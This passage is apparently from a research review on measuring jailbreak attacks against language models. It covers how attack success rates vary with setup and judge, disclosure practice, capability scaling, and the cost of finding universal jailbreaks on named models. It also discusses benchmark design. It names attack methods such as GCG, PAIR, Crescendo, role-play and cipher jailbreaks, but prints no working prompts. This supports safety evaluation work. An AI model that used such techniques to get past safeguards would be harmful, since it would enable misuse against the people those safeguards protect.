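A defense that a well-funded team can beat may still stop most of the people who try to misuse a model. Nasr and colleagues, for example, consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether each defense could be beaten, not how hard it would be, so their success rates don't estimate how often ordinary misuse would succeed.

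The 2025 prototype offers some support for this view. None of the testers' successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers, such as "God-Mode". But the prototype refused 44% of all traffic, and a filter that strict will block a lot of ordinary misuse along with legitimate requests, so this isn't good evidence about filters that a company would deploy.

A defense can also help by making successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that got past the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who has to use such methods gets worse answers, but the ASR won't reflect this unless the judge checks answer quality.

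The main objection is that a hard-to-find attack may have to be found only once. If its finder posts a reusable prompt, everyone else can copy it. The jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek's V4-Pro came from social media and needed no changes. A defense that is hard to beat gives lasting protection only if each new user or request requires new effort, or if the provider blocks shared attacks quickly.

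A defense may also show little gain on newer models because the common attacks it blocks already fail there. Luo and Han tested three popular prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona. None worked on GPT-4o, although plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time with the same number of tries. A filter that recognized only those persona prompts would have stopped no successful attacks on GPT-4o, however accurate it was.

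To show that a defense gives useful partial protection, a team would need to test it against the attacks that ordinary users try. These could be jailbreaks that people shared after the developers finished the defense, or attempts from a provider's logs. The team would run them on a current model with and without the defense, allow the same number of tries in both cases, and report how many harmless requests the defense blocked. It would also need to repeat the test after attackers have had time to share what worked, and measure how much effort a first success takes with and without the defense.

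Luo and Han did part of this, using published attacks that nobody had tuned to their filters. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the four filters gained 73 points but also refused 7.2% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. That is a good reason to use them on that model against people who copy attacks from papers, even if a determined attacker could get through.

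## What later safety research can build on

An attack paper usually supports several claims besides its headline success rate, such as that an attack exists, that it works better than an older one, or that certain models are easier to attack. One verified success proves that an attack exists, and that remains true of the tested version after the provider replaces it. Comparisons between attacks or models are harder to preserve because they depend on rates that measure the same thing.

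### How solid the existing results are

In March 2025, Beyer and colleagues argued that small sets of test requests, inconsistent code and unreliable judges can make it impossible to tell which attacks and defenses work. They ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate (ASR) was 85% with the chat template from a popular software library and 77% with the template that Meta recommends. Storing the weights at 8 bits as well lowered it to 71%. Leaving out the system message brought it down to 47%. Two papers could therefore report rates 14 or even 38 points apart for the same attack on the same model.

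Two popular judges scored about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates based on their scores differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreak research has a deeper problem than noisy measurement. The field has no formal definition of a harmful answer and no limit on what an attacker may type, and people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Earlier research on adversarial examples had a narrow standard task, in which the attacker could change each pixel of an image only slightly. Researchers could measure success exactly and have a program search for the worst case. Even that task remains largely unsolved after a decade.

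Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether it aims to find real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can reveal a real vulnerability even if nobody can define harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems on which results can accumulate. For example, researchers could study only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length. A defense that failed against these would have little chance against unrestricted attackers, though one that succeeded might still be easy to beat, because real attackers would not limit themselves to such prefixes.

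Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for less pessimism. A small test is enough when the effect is large, as when adaptive attacks succeed on nearly all of 50 requests. Other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measurements, including image generation, where critics considered the standard metrics biased. That comparison works better for attacks than for defenses, because people could see that generated images were improving, but they can't tell by looking at a defense that it has no undiscovered weakness.

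### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but it would not make the comparison fairer. Comparing an attack that gets 392 answers per request with one that gets a single answer has the same flaw.

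Reruns on newer models often break this condition in a less obvious way. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which researchers construct on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which they construct on another system. If a later team takes prompts that were tuned to an old model and sends them to a new one, the direct attack becomes a transfer attack. When static attacks succeed less often on newer models, the comparison may therefore be between direct attacks on the old model and transfer attacks on the new one, even if the harness is identical.

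The second condition is measurement validity, meaning the rates must accurately measure the quantities in question. Judge errors and badly chosen requests both threaten it. JailbreakRadar's 160 requests are supposed to break companies' usage policies, but the tested models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. JailbreakRadar reported that attacks succeeded on over 80% of requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly allowed in two.

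Such requests could also distort a comparison over time. If a developer made its next model less cautious about harmless political questions, the success rate would rise and the new model would look less safe. Subtracting the success rate without a jailbreak, as MLCommons does, helps only partly, because a jailbreak may still count as successful when the answer breaks no policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model that specifies what counts as success, what population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and may do. Two teams can then use different judges or different requests and still estimate the same quantity, as long as each checks its judge's errors on its own target. This is more useful to later researchers than requiring them to keep everything identical, which they can't do once a provider retires the model or the judge.

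They don't apply their argument to testing that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find bad behavior without measuring how common it is.

### Jailbreaks as vulnerability reports

People who report software flaws want them fixed, so nobody would call a bug report unreproducible just because the patched program no longer has the bug. A researcher traditionally tells the vendor in private, allows a limited time for a fix and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want the same system for jailbreaks, and say that companies that learn of one "can usually implement a fix". On this view, reporting an attack has achieved its purpose if a fix stops the attack from working.

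Much jailbreak research has a good defense, which is that a useful report only has to show that a fault exists in a particular version and give the developer enough detail to find it. It doesn't need a precise attack success rate or a comparison with other attacks. The US government's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak followed a similar logic. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government restricted access after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. The jailbreak's exact success rate apparently mattered much less.

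However, a jailbreak that stops working counts as a success only if a fix caused it, and many developers never receive a report. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes researchers who don't report flaws, or who tell only one developer when several are affected. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, and got only an automated reply. If that jailbreak fails on a later model, that won't be evidence that the reporting system worked.

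Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. These figures would help outsiders tell whether an attack failed because the developer had fixed the vulnerability or because the attack transferred badly. Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, so other researchers may never learn what the fix was or whether it lasted.

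A fix can also block a particular prompt while leaving the underlying weakness in place. When FAR.AI's researchers assembled attacks for their *AI Security Leaderboard*, they expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they rewrote the underlying techniques in new forms. Combinations of their 67 building blocks, which include role-play, encodings and false claims of authority, still worked on two companies' flagship models in July 2026. The researchers didn't report comparing the original prompts with the rewritten ones, so their assumption about patching is untested. The unmodified prompt that worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a counterexample. Still, a later team will probably learn more from an account of why an attack worked than from the exact prompt.

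The vulnerability argument doesn't cover estimates of robustness or comparisons between methods. A developer that has fixed 20 jailbreaks may have 5 left or 5,000, and it can't learn which from the reports alone. A researcher who writes that a new attack reaches a 95% success rate where an older one reached 60% is making a claim about measurement, and a later fix neither confirms that claim nor excuses an error in it.

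### Attackers, targets and the capability gap

A relationship that holds across many models might stay valid longer than any single attack success rate. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked for such a relationship in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They removed the refusals of 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and tested 29 targets. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each pairing, the researchers kept the success rate of the best attack.

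They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. To compare an attacker's score a with a target's score t, both written as fractions, they used the gap

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

Their median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For a target that scores 62%, it predicts an ASR of about 9% for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that also scores 62%, and 68% for one that scores 80%. A published rate can therefore become too low even for unchanged downloaded weights, because better attacking models have appeared.

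When Panfilov and colleagues looked at the targets alone, capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable they were (R² = 0.83). *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, reported a much weaker link in data from a public competition in which people attacked models. More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097, according to the talk's summary).

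The two results are compatible, largely because they involve different attackers. The strongest attacker in the first study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, well below the more capable targets. People in a competition can invent new approaches and learn from what works. If they were far more capable than all the targets, they would be near the top of the S-curve, which is almost flat, so the target's capability would make little difference. The link would also look weak if the competition's models were similarly capable.

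Two sources also suggest that a developer's safety efforts can matter more than a model's general capability. Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models before calculating the 0.83 because these were far more robust than their test scores predicted. They suspect that unusually heavy safety training was the reason. Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, not to models becoming smarter.

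Panfilov and colleagues disagree with Davies's team about the future. They predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability, and they represent a human by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Davies's team had jailbroken every model it tried and had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenses improved. A fixed score leaves out that kind of learning, a limitation Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge.

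The general finding that stronger models make better attackers will probably last, but the values of k and b probably won't, because they depend on four attacks and on a test that becomes less informative as more models approach a perfect score.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that changing the judge PAIR uses during the attack affected which prompt it picked as its best, but hardly changed the success rate when the researchers scored the answers to all 25 prompts afterwards. A later team that no longer has access to the original judge could therefore use another one inside the attack, as long as the team scores every answer afterwards. The researchers tested this with only two small attacking models, so it would be worth repeating with stronger ones.

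### How much a jailbreak damages the answers

General findings can also go out of date. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues used the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of ability that can occur when a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals. One example is the drop in accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions with known answers. When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Extra thinking accounts for part of that difference, but the loss also generally shrank as models got stronger across the rest of the set.

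The main reason seems to be that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some ciphers that Claude Opus 4.5 could. A model that can't read a question will answer it badly, so part of what looked like a property of jailbreaks was a limitation of weaker models.

Jailbreaks can still reduce the strongest models' performance on some tasks. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that required the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40%. A serious attempt at misuse may resemble that task more than it resembles a multiple-choice test.

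Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that developers not count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. This is sensible even if the loss remains large on some tasks, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that causes the smallest loss. Future studies can build on the more specific finding that the loss depends on whether the model can follow the jailbreak and how much reasoning the task needs.

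### Measuring the attacker's effort

Researchers can also measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many harmful requests. Davies's team took about 10 minutes to find one for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes a comparison of two models sound like a general trend.

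The improvement also applies only to certain requests. In another of Davies's examples, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An ASR averaged over all topics could hide this difference.

Time to jailbreak, which Davies calls a rough metric, depends on what the attackers already know. The 10-minute result came from a public attack the team already had, and the model might have lasted much longer if nobody had published that attack. If someone published the seven-hour method too, the measured time could drop to minutes even though the model hadn't changed.

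FAR.AI's leaderboard uses money instead of time. Its researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and another 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. These are the July 2026 results, with the cost limit for the two strongest models from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

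| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost depends heavily on the attacker's skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an expert would need far fewer tries. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. No successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and there were more than 100 million possible combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them might work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

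FAR.AI also tested three earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so counting universal jailbreaks can't show whether their successors are safer. Franco's ordinary success rates did differ between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because they counted individual successes that fall far short of a universal jailbreak. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers in the other four areas, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

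The biology results may make the models look safer than they are, because FAR.AI's judge missed a third of real biology jailbreaks. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% cutoff. The error rate evidently varies, since 10 combinations passed the cutoff on Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than a count of zero in cyberattacks, where the judge missed far fewer jailbreaks.

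The cost figures will age. They assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, presumably depend on the price of querying each model, and leave out adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI considers especially effective against the most robust models. Less than a week after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak may have been of a kind FAR.AI didn't test, so it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but it does make "over $14,000" a poor estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

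FAR.AI plans to make its test harder as attacks improve. This will keep the leaderboard relevant, but a future model's cost won't be comparable with Grok 4.5's $58 unless someone also runs the July 2026 version of the test on that model. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because other ways of calculating the cost that FAR.AI tried changed the amounts but not the order.

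## Which reporting and benchmarking practices help

Good records can't keep an attack working on the next model, and nobody should want them to. They can prevent avoidable losses, such as a badly rebuilt attack, and help later teams detect changes that a provider didn't announce. Sometimes they only document which system a number described. This table matches the main practices to the failures they address:

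| Practice | Failure | What the practice does | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot and test date | An alias or safeguard changes | Documents | Plausible |
| Provider and full settings | A rerun uses a different setup | Prevents | Plausible (the harm is measured) |
| Stored prompts and complete answers | The judge changes or the model closes | Detects the judge's effect, preserves evidence | Measured |
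| Judge version | The judge changes | Documents, or prevents if the team saves the weights | Plausible |
| Runnable code | A second team rebuilds the attack badly | Prevents | Measured on five attacks |
| Common harness | Teams' setups differ | Prevents | Plausible (labor savings are measured) |
| Scheduled reruns with unchanged reference models | Silent updates, changes in the harness or judge | Detects | Plausible |
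| Private or renewed test sets | Developers patch or train on the test | Delays | Plausible |

### Measured and plausible benefits

Sharing runnable code has the clearest measured benefit. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it, and attack success rates averaged about 20 points higher with the code. Code records details that authors may not think to put in a paper. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one invisible whitespace token could lower GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 28%.

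Stored answers have also proved useful, since they let Mu test newer judges on Huang and colleagues' data without querying GPT-4o-mini again.

Researchers have measured the harm of leaving out model names and settings. The same attack on the same model can score 47% or 85% depending on the setup, so a reader who doesn't know the setup can't interpret the number. But nobody seems to have checked whether results reproduce better when papers report these details in full. There are few good examples to study, since all 72 papers reviewed in *Chasing Shadows* had at least one of nine common flaws.

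Reporting an exact snapshot and a date only documents the target. A reader can then tell whether a Fable 5 result came before or after Anthropic changed the classifier in July 2026, but this doesn't make the June version available again.

A common harness saves work. Fang and colleagues' system took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a runnable attack, and its versions of attacks that had original code used 58% fewer lines. At that speed, a team could run dozens of attacks on every new model. But nobody has tested whether two teams using the same harness would get the same attack success rate.

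Testing models with the same harness makes them comparable within one study. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested the four models under identical conditions, so different test setups can't explain why some cost so much more to jailbreak than others.

Researchers who share a harness also share its errors, so their results are consistent but wrong in the same way. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG often failed to filter out attack strings that no user could send through an ordinary chat.

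Many researchers don't use the shared toolboxes. Beyer and colleagues say the toolboxes are often inflexible, unreliable or too complicated, and that universities give little credit for maintaining them. They want conference guidelines to require good practice and reviewers to reject papers that ignore it. That might work, although reviewers can check that a paper names its model snapshot more easily than they can check that its code runs.

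### Reruns with an unchanged reference model

A team that repeats a jailbreak test every month can also run it on a downloaded model, using the same software and settings each time. This shows how much the success rate varies by chance and helps the team find the cause of a change. Suppose the same prompts succeed on 60% of requests to a commercial endpoint in March and 40% in April. If the rate on the downloaded model stays at 50%, the service has probably changed. If that rate also falls, from 50% to 32%, the cause is more likely the judge or the harness.

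Attacks should succeed on the reference model about half the time, since a rate of 0% cannot fall. The model also needs to run on the team's own hardware, because a control should vary as little as possible. Chao and colleagues saw small differences, of 1 to 3 points, between some models run locally and the same models queried through a hosting company.

Even a perfect control won't reveal every problem. If a new model starts returning empty replies and the judge counts them as jailbreaks, the reference model's score won't change, because its replies haven't changed. To catch errors like this, someone still has to read a sample of the new model's replies.

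### What JailbreakBench's archive preserved

JailbreakBench, which Chao and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known attempt to keep good records of jailbreak results. For each attack, its archive holds the prompts, the target model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Every submission to the public leaderboard automatically includes the test date and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service.

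The archive has preserved some prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a now-offline website where people shared handwritten jailbreaks. Within two months of the archive's release, other researchers were using its prompts, judge instructions or request list.

Chao and colleagues also considered decay when choosing their judge. They compared six judges with human labels on 300 examples. The best two were Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the labels 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4, which agreed 90.3% of the time. The team picked Llama because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it. OpenAI has since shut GPT-4 down, so this was a good decision. The team also barred submitted attacks and defenses from using the same judge internally, to keep people from tuning their methods to its mistakes.

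The scoring did change, though. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after the first version of the paper, so the Llama 3 judge must have replaced an earlier one. Chao and colleagues say they are open to replacing it again if a better one appears. Changing judges does little harm when the answers are stored, because the new judge can score them too.

The answers JailbreakBench stores may be too short for some later judges, because by default it stops each one after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. A judge that checks whether an answer is complete, as JailMeter does, would have trouble scoring a truncated one. Teams that store answers should let the model finish them.

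The archive didn't keep results on commercial models from decaying either. GCG's success rate dropped after the prompts came out, and OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 preview that JailbreakBench used.

A subtler drawback is that an archive of prompts makes static testing very easy. Chao and colleagues tested defenses by reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended model. In this test, the SmoothLLM defense lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 4%. They acknowledge that this is the simplest kind of test. Someone who downloads the prompts and reports only a static result like this one would repeat the mistake that made so many defense results look good. To test a defense properly, a later team needs the attack's code as well as its prompts.

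### Why a gap of 7.57 isn't progress from 19.8

The nonprofit consortium MLCommons has released two versions of a jailbreak benchmark, a year apart. Both report a resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate before attack − safe-answer rate under attack

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5. The paper by Maple and colleagues covers version 1.0. Here are the two side by side:

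| | v0.5 (October 2025) | v1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Original requests (seed prompts) | 1,200 | 264 |
| Categories of harm | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks analyzed | At least 19 | 11 |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Safe-answer rate before attack | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe-answer rate under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
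| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

(These are the results for text-only systems, all of them with open weights. Version 1.0 ran a twelfth attack but left it out because of a problem with the judge.)

Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models became much harder to jailbreak in a year, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

The choice of systems alone could explain most of the difference. The three smaller systems in v1.0, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 result. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger systems must have averaged roughly zero. If the two systems that MLCommons lost before testing were small ones with gaps like the other three, including them would have raised the average to about 10. Their absence from a hosting company's catalog may therefore have lowered the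 average by almost three points.

The requests differ too. For v1.0, MLCommons screened about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems. It kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely, then favored those that most systems had answered safely. Two people chose the final 24 in each category from the top 75. This is a sensible way to find requests where a jailbreak can change the answer, but the selection partly determines the safe-answer rate before attack.

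The mix of attacks matters at least as much. In v1.0, models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time before any attack. Role-play and template attacks raised that to 35.7%, an increase of about 25 points. Encoding tricks, direct override instructions and small changes of wording raised it to only 12.0% to 14.9%, an increase of 1 to 4 points. MLCommons could therefore change the average a great deal just by adding or removing weak attacks.

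In v1.0, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers among the 859 that people labeled to test it. At that rate, it should flag at least 37.9% of any system's answers, even if none are unsafe, but it flagged only 11.08% of the benchmark's answers before attack and 18.65% under attack. It must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the labeled ones. The same problem appears in v0.5, where the judge flagged 29.7% of safe answers in testing but only 20.11% of all answers before attack. Perhaps the labeled answers included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Whatever the reason, nobody can use these error rates to correct either release's results.

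Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not. None of the 39 systems in v0.5 had a negative gap. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the system recognized the jailbreak, that it didn't understand the disguised request, or that the judge didn't understand the answer, but they can't determine from their data which is correct.

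A negative gap does not prove robustness. Suppose a system answers 11% of plain requests unsafely, and one of 11 attacks works every time while the other ten never work. The average unsafe rate under attack is then about 9%, and the gap is minus 2 points, even though an attacker who knows the right method always succeeds. Something like this may be true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since Struppek and colleagues found that an old public role-play worked on it every time.

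### Unreproduced rates and a model on both sides

Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates, and weak attack settings probably don't explain why. They tried each attack's documented options on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the options that succeeded most often.

MLCommons keeps its attack list secret, so the paper doesn't name the attacks or give the size of the shortfalls. A researcher therefore can't use it to check whether a particular published rate held up.

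Good record-keeping caught one error, but only after the test. MLCommons' rules bar any model used to create attacks from also being a target, since attacks tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts. The target list included the same checkpoint (set of trained weights) in a compressed format, but the overlap was missed at first because that version had a different name, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo.

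Maple and colleagues kept both the attack and the system, and say that this may overstate the system's gap. They calculate that dropping the attack wouldn't change the system's grade, but the calculation doesn't account for their use of the same model, along with two others, to choose the attack settings. For v1.1, they plan to check the list of targets against a list of attack and judge models before testing, and to match models by checkpoint instead of by the name a host gives them. Any team that uses one model to attack another could do the same with almost no extra work.

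### Linking two releases

A benchmark has to change because attacks and judges improve. For v1.1, MLCommons plans a new judge, more human labels, more attacks and a private source of requests. These changes are worthwhile, but they would make the new results incomparable with v1.0 unless some systems are tested on both versions. Testing companies handle new versions of an exam in much the same way, by having one group of people take both.

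Here is a made-up example with three downloaded models:

| | Gap on the old release | Gap on the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 17 |
| Model B | 18 | 12 |
| Model C | 12 | 7 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

The models haven't changed, so the six-point difference comes from the test. The difference is larger for Model A than for Model C, so subtracting six from every old result would be slightly wrong. A straight line fits better:

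new gap = (5/6 × old gap) − 3

Now suppose the old release reported an average gap of 20 points for one set of systems, and the new release reports 8 for a different set. The line converts the old 20 to about 13.7 on the new test. So roughly 6.3 points of the 12-point drop come from the change of test, and the other 5.7 come from the change of systems.

Even those 5.7 points may not be progress, since the new set could contain more large models. To measure progress, the team would compare a model with its own successor, using the same release for both.

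The team should test the line on a model it left out when fitting the line. Suppose Model D had a gap of 15 on the old release, and the line predicts 9.5 on the new one. If the measured gap is 1, the change between releases affects models differently, and no single formula will convert results from one release to the other. This seems quite likely, given how differently the small and large systems behaved in v1.0. The shared models should therefore vary in both size and age.

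Three models would also be too few. With 264 requests, a single system's rate of about 11% unsafe answers before attack has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, which is most of the six-point difference the link is supposed to measure. A real link would need more models, more requests or both.

MLCommons could probably still link v0.5 to v1.0. At least three of the eight systems in v1.0 (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B) were available when it compiled its v0.5 list in August 2025. Some of them may be among the 39 systems tested for v0.5, but outsiders can't tell because the public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists systems only under labels such as "De-Identified System 1". Running the old test on a model now would take about 24,000 answers, which is practical for an open model. If MLCommons has kept the v0.5 answers, overlap scoring would show how much the change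 of judge contributed, without querying the systems again.

The benchmark grades each system against a reference system, but this doesn't solve the problem because the grade depends on the reference's unsafe rate. A system is "Good" if its unsafe rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, and "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times. The cutoffs on the v0.5 results page imply that its reference system gave unsafe answers about 15.4% of the time. A system with a 10% unsafe rate would be "Good" against that reference but only "Fair" against one with a 5% rate.

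For v1.0, the reference is whichever of the three small systems ranked second before attack. It stays fixed within the release, so grades before and under attack are comparable. To make grades comparable between releases, MLCommons would have to keep the same reference model and run it on each new version.

Fang and colleagues also list versioned releases with regression tests as future work. These tests check that old results still come out the same. Linking is therefore well understood, but the main jailbreak benchmarks have not yet put it into practice.

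### Public and private test sets

When researchers publish their prompts, anyone can check the result, but developers can also block those exact prompts or train on them, and other people can misuse them. Private prompts stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

Chao and colleagues make a good case for publishing JailbreakBench's archive of jailbreak prompts. Most attack code was already public, so serious attackers could produce such prompts themselves, and much of the information the prompts elicit is available through search engines. Chao and colleagues also expected developers to make their models safer by training on the archive, and they shared the prompts with leading AI companies before the release. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the benchmark's early users.

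A published benchmark becomes less informative when developers train on its prompts, because a low attack success rate may then show only that the model has learned to recognize those prompts. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk study, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, the stages of its judging process and the judge's error rates, but not the attack prompts or code. It also withholds the models that make up the judge, so that developers can't tune their systems to score well with it. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't rerun the judging.

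Secrecy also has drawbacks for the people a benchmark is supposed to help. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it. MLCommons can't yet provide margins of error that include the judge's mistakes, but it expects to publish such results once it can.

Running a private test on a closed model also makes the test less private, because the model's developer receives every prompt and may keep it. MLCommons tested only open-weight systems in v1.0, partly to control who retained the data and partly because it was concerned that the terms of service of closed systems might forbid such tests. As a result, the benchmark with the most carefully protected prompts doesn't cover the commercial models that most people use.

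PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary program in which the US standards agency tests submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. The program covers AI models generally and is starting with a few tasks. The agency cautions against reading too much into the early results.

One compromise, suggested by Beyer and colleagues, is to release a new held-out test set regularly, perhaps every quarter. The organizers could test current models on each set while it was still private, then publish it so that others could check the results. Testing a few of the same models on consecutive sets would link the results. This wouldn't suit prompts that remain dangerous after publication, such as a working jailbreak for weapons questions on an open model that nobody can patch.

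Benchmark organizers can also keep a public set and a private set of similar prompts. If a developer has trained on the public prompts, its model should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones. The comparison works only if the two sets were equally hard to begin with, which the organizers could check on models released before either set existed.

### Controlled access

MLCommons addresses the conflict with controlled access. It keeps the prompts, answers, human labels and scores, and lets authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine them. This is much better than secrecy alone, because a reviewer could find a faulty attack or a misjudged answer without publishing a working jailbreak, and the evidence would survive even if the target model became unavailable.

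The main weakness is that the organization under review decides who may review it. AI Snake Oil made a similar objection when OpenAI chose which researchers could keep using Codex. The only outside review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues report so far was by one of MLCommons' own member organizations. That reviewer may have been rigorous, but a skeptic would want one with no connection to the project.

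Controlled access also costs money for as long as the records matter, because somebody has to store them securely, check applicants and answer their questions. A graduate student who wants to reuse 200 old answers probably won't go through an application that takes months. And if the organization holding the records closes or loses interest, they may disappear, which is less likely with files that hundreds of people have downloaded.

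An independent archive with a published policy on who qualifies would remove some of these problems. It could also set a date after which less dangerous records became public. Meanwhile, any team can publish a hash of its private files on the day of the test, so later reviewers can confirm that nobody has altered them.

### A minimum record for a paper

General guidance on AI testing is improving. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers test design, code, and running and debugging tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes disclosure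 principles for developers, governments and independent researchers.

Goel and colleagues come closer to what a jailbreak paper needs. Their "Minimal Artifact Set" for auditors includes the versions of the requests and the judge, details of the hardware and software, and a log of every prompt and answer with its time, model version and attack settings. A paper also needs enough detail for someone to rerun the attack. A short record that would cover most of the failures described so far is:

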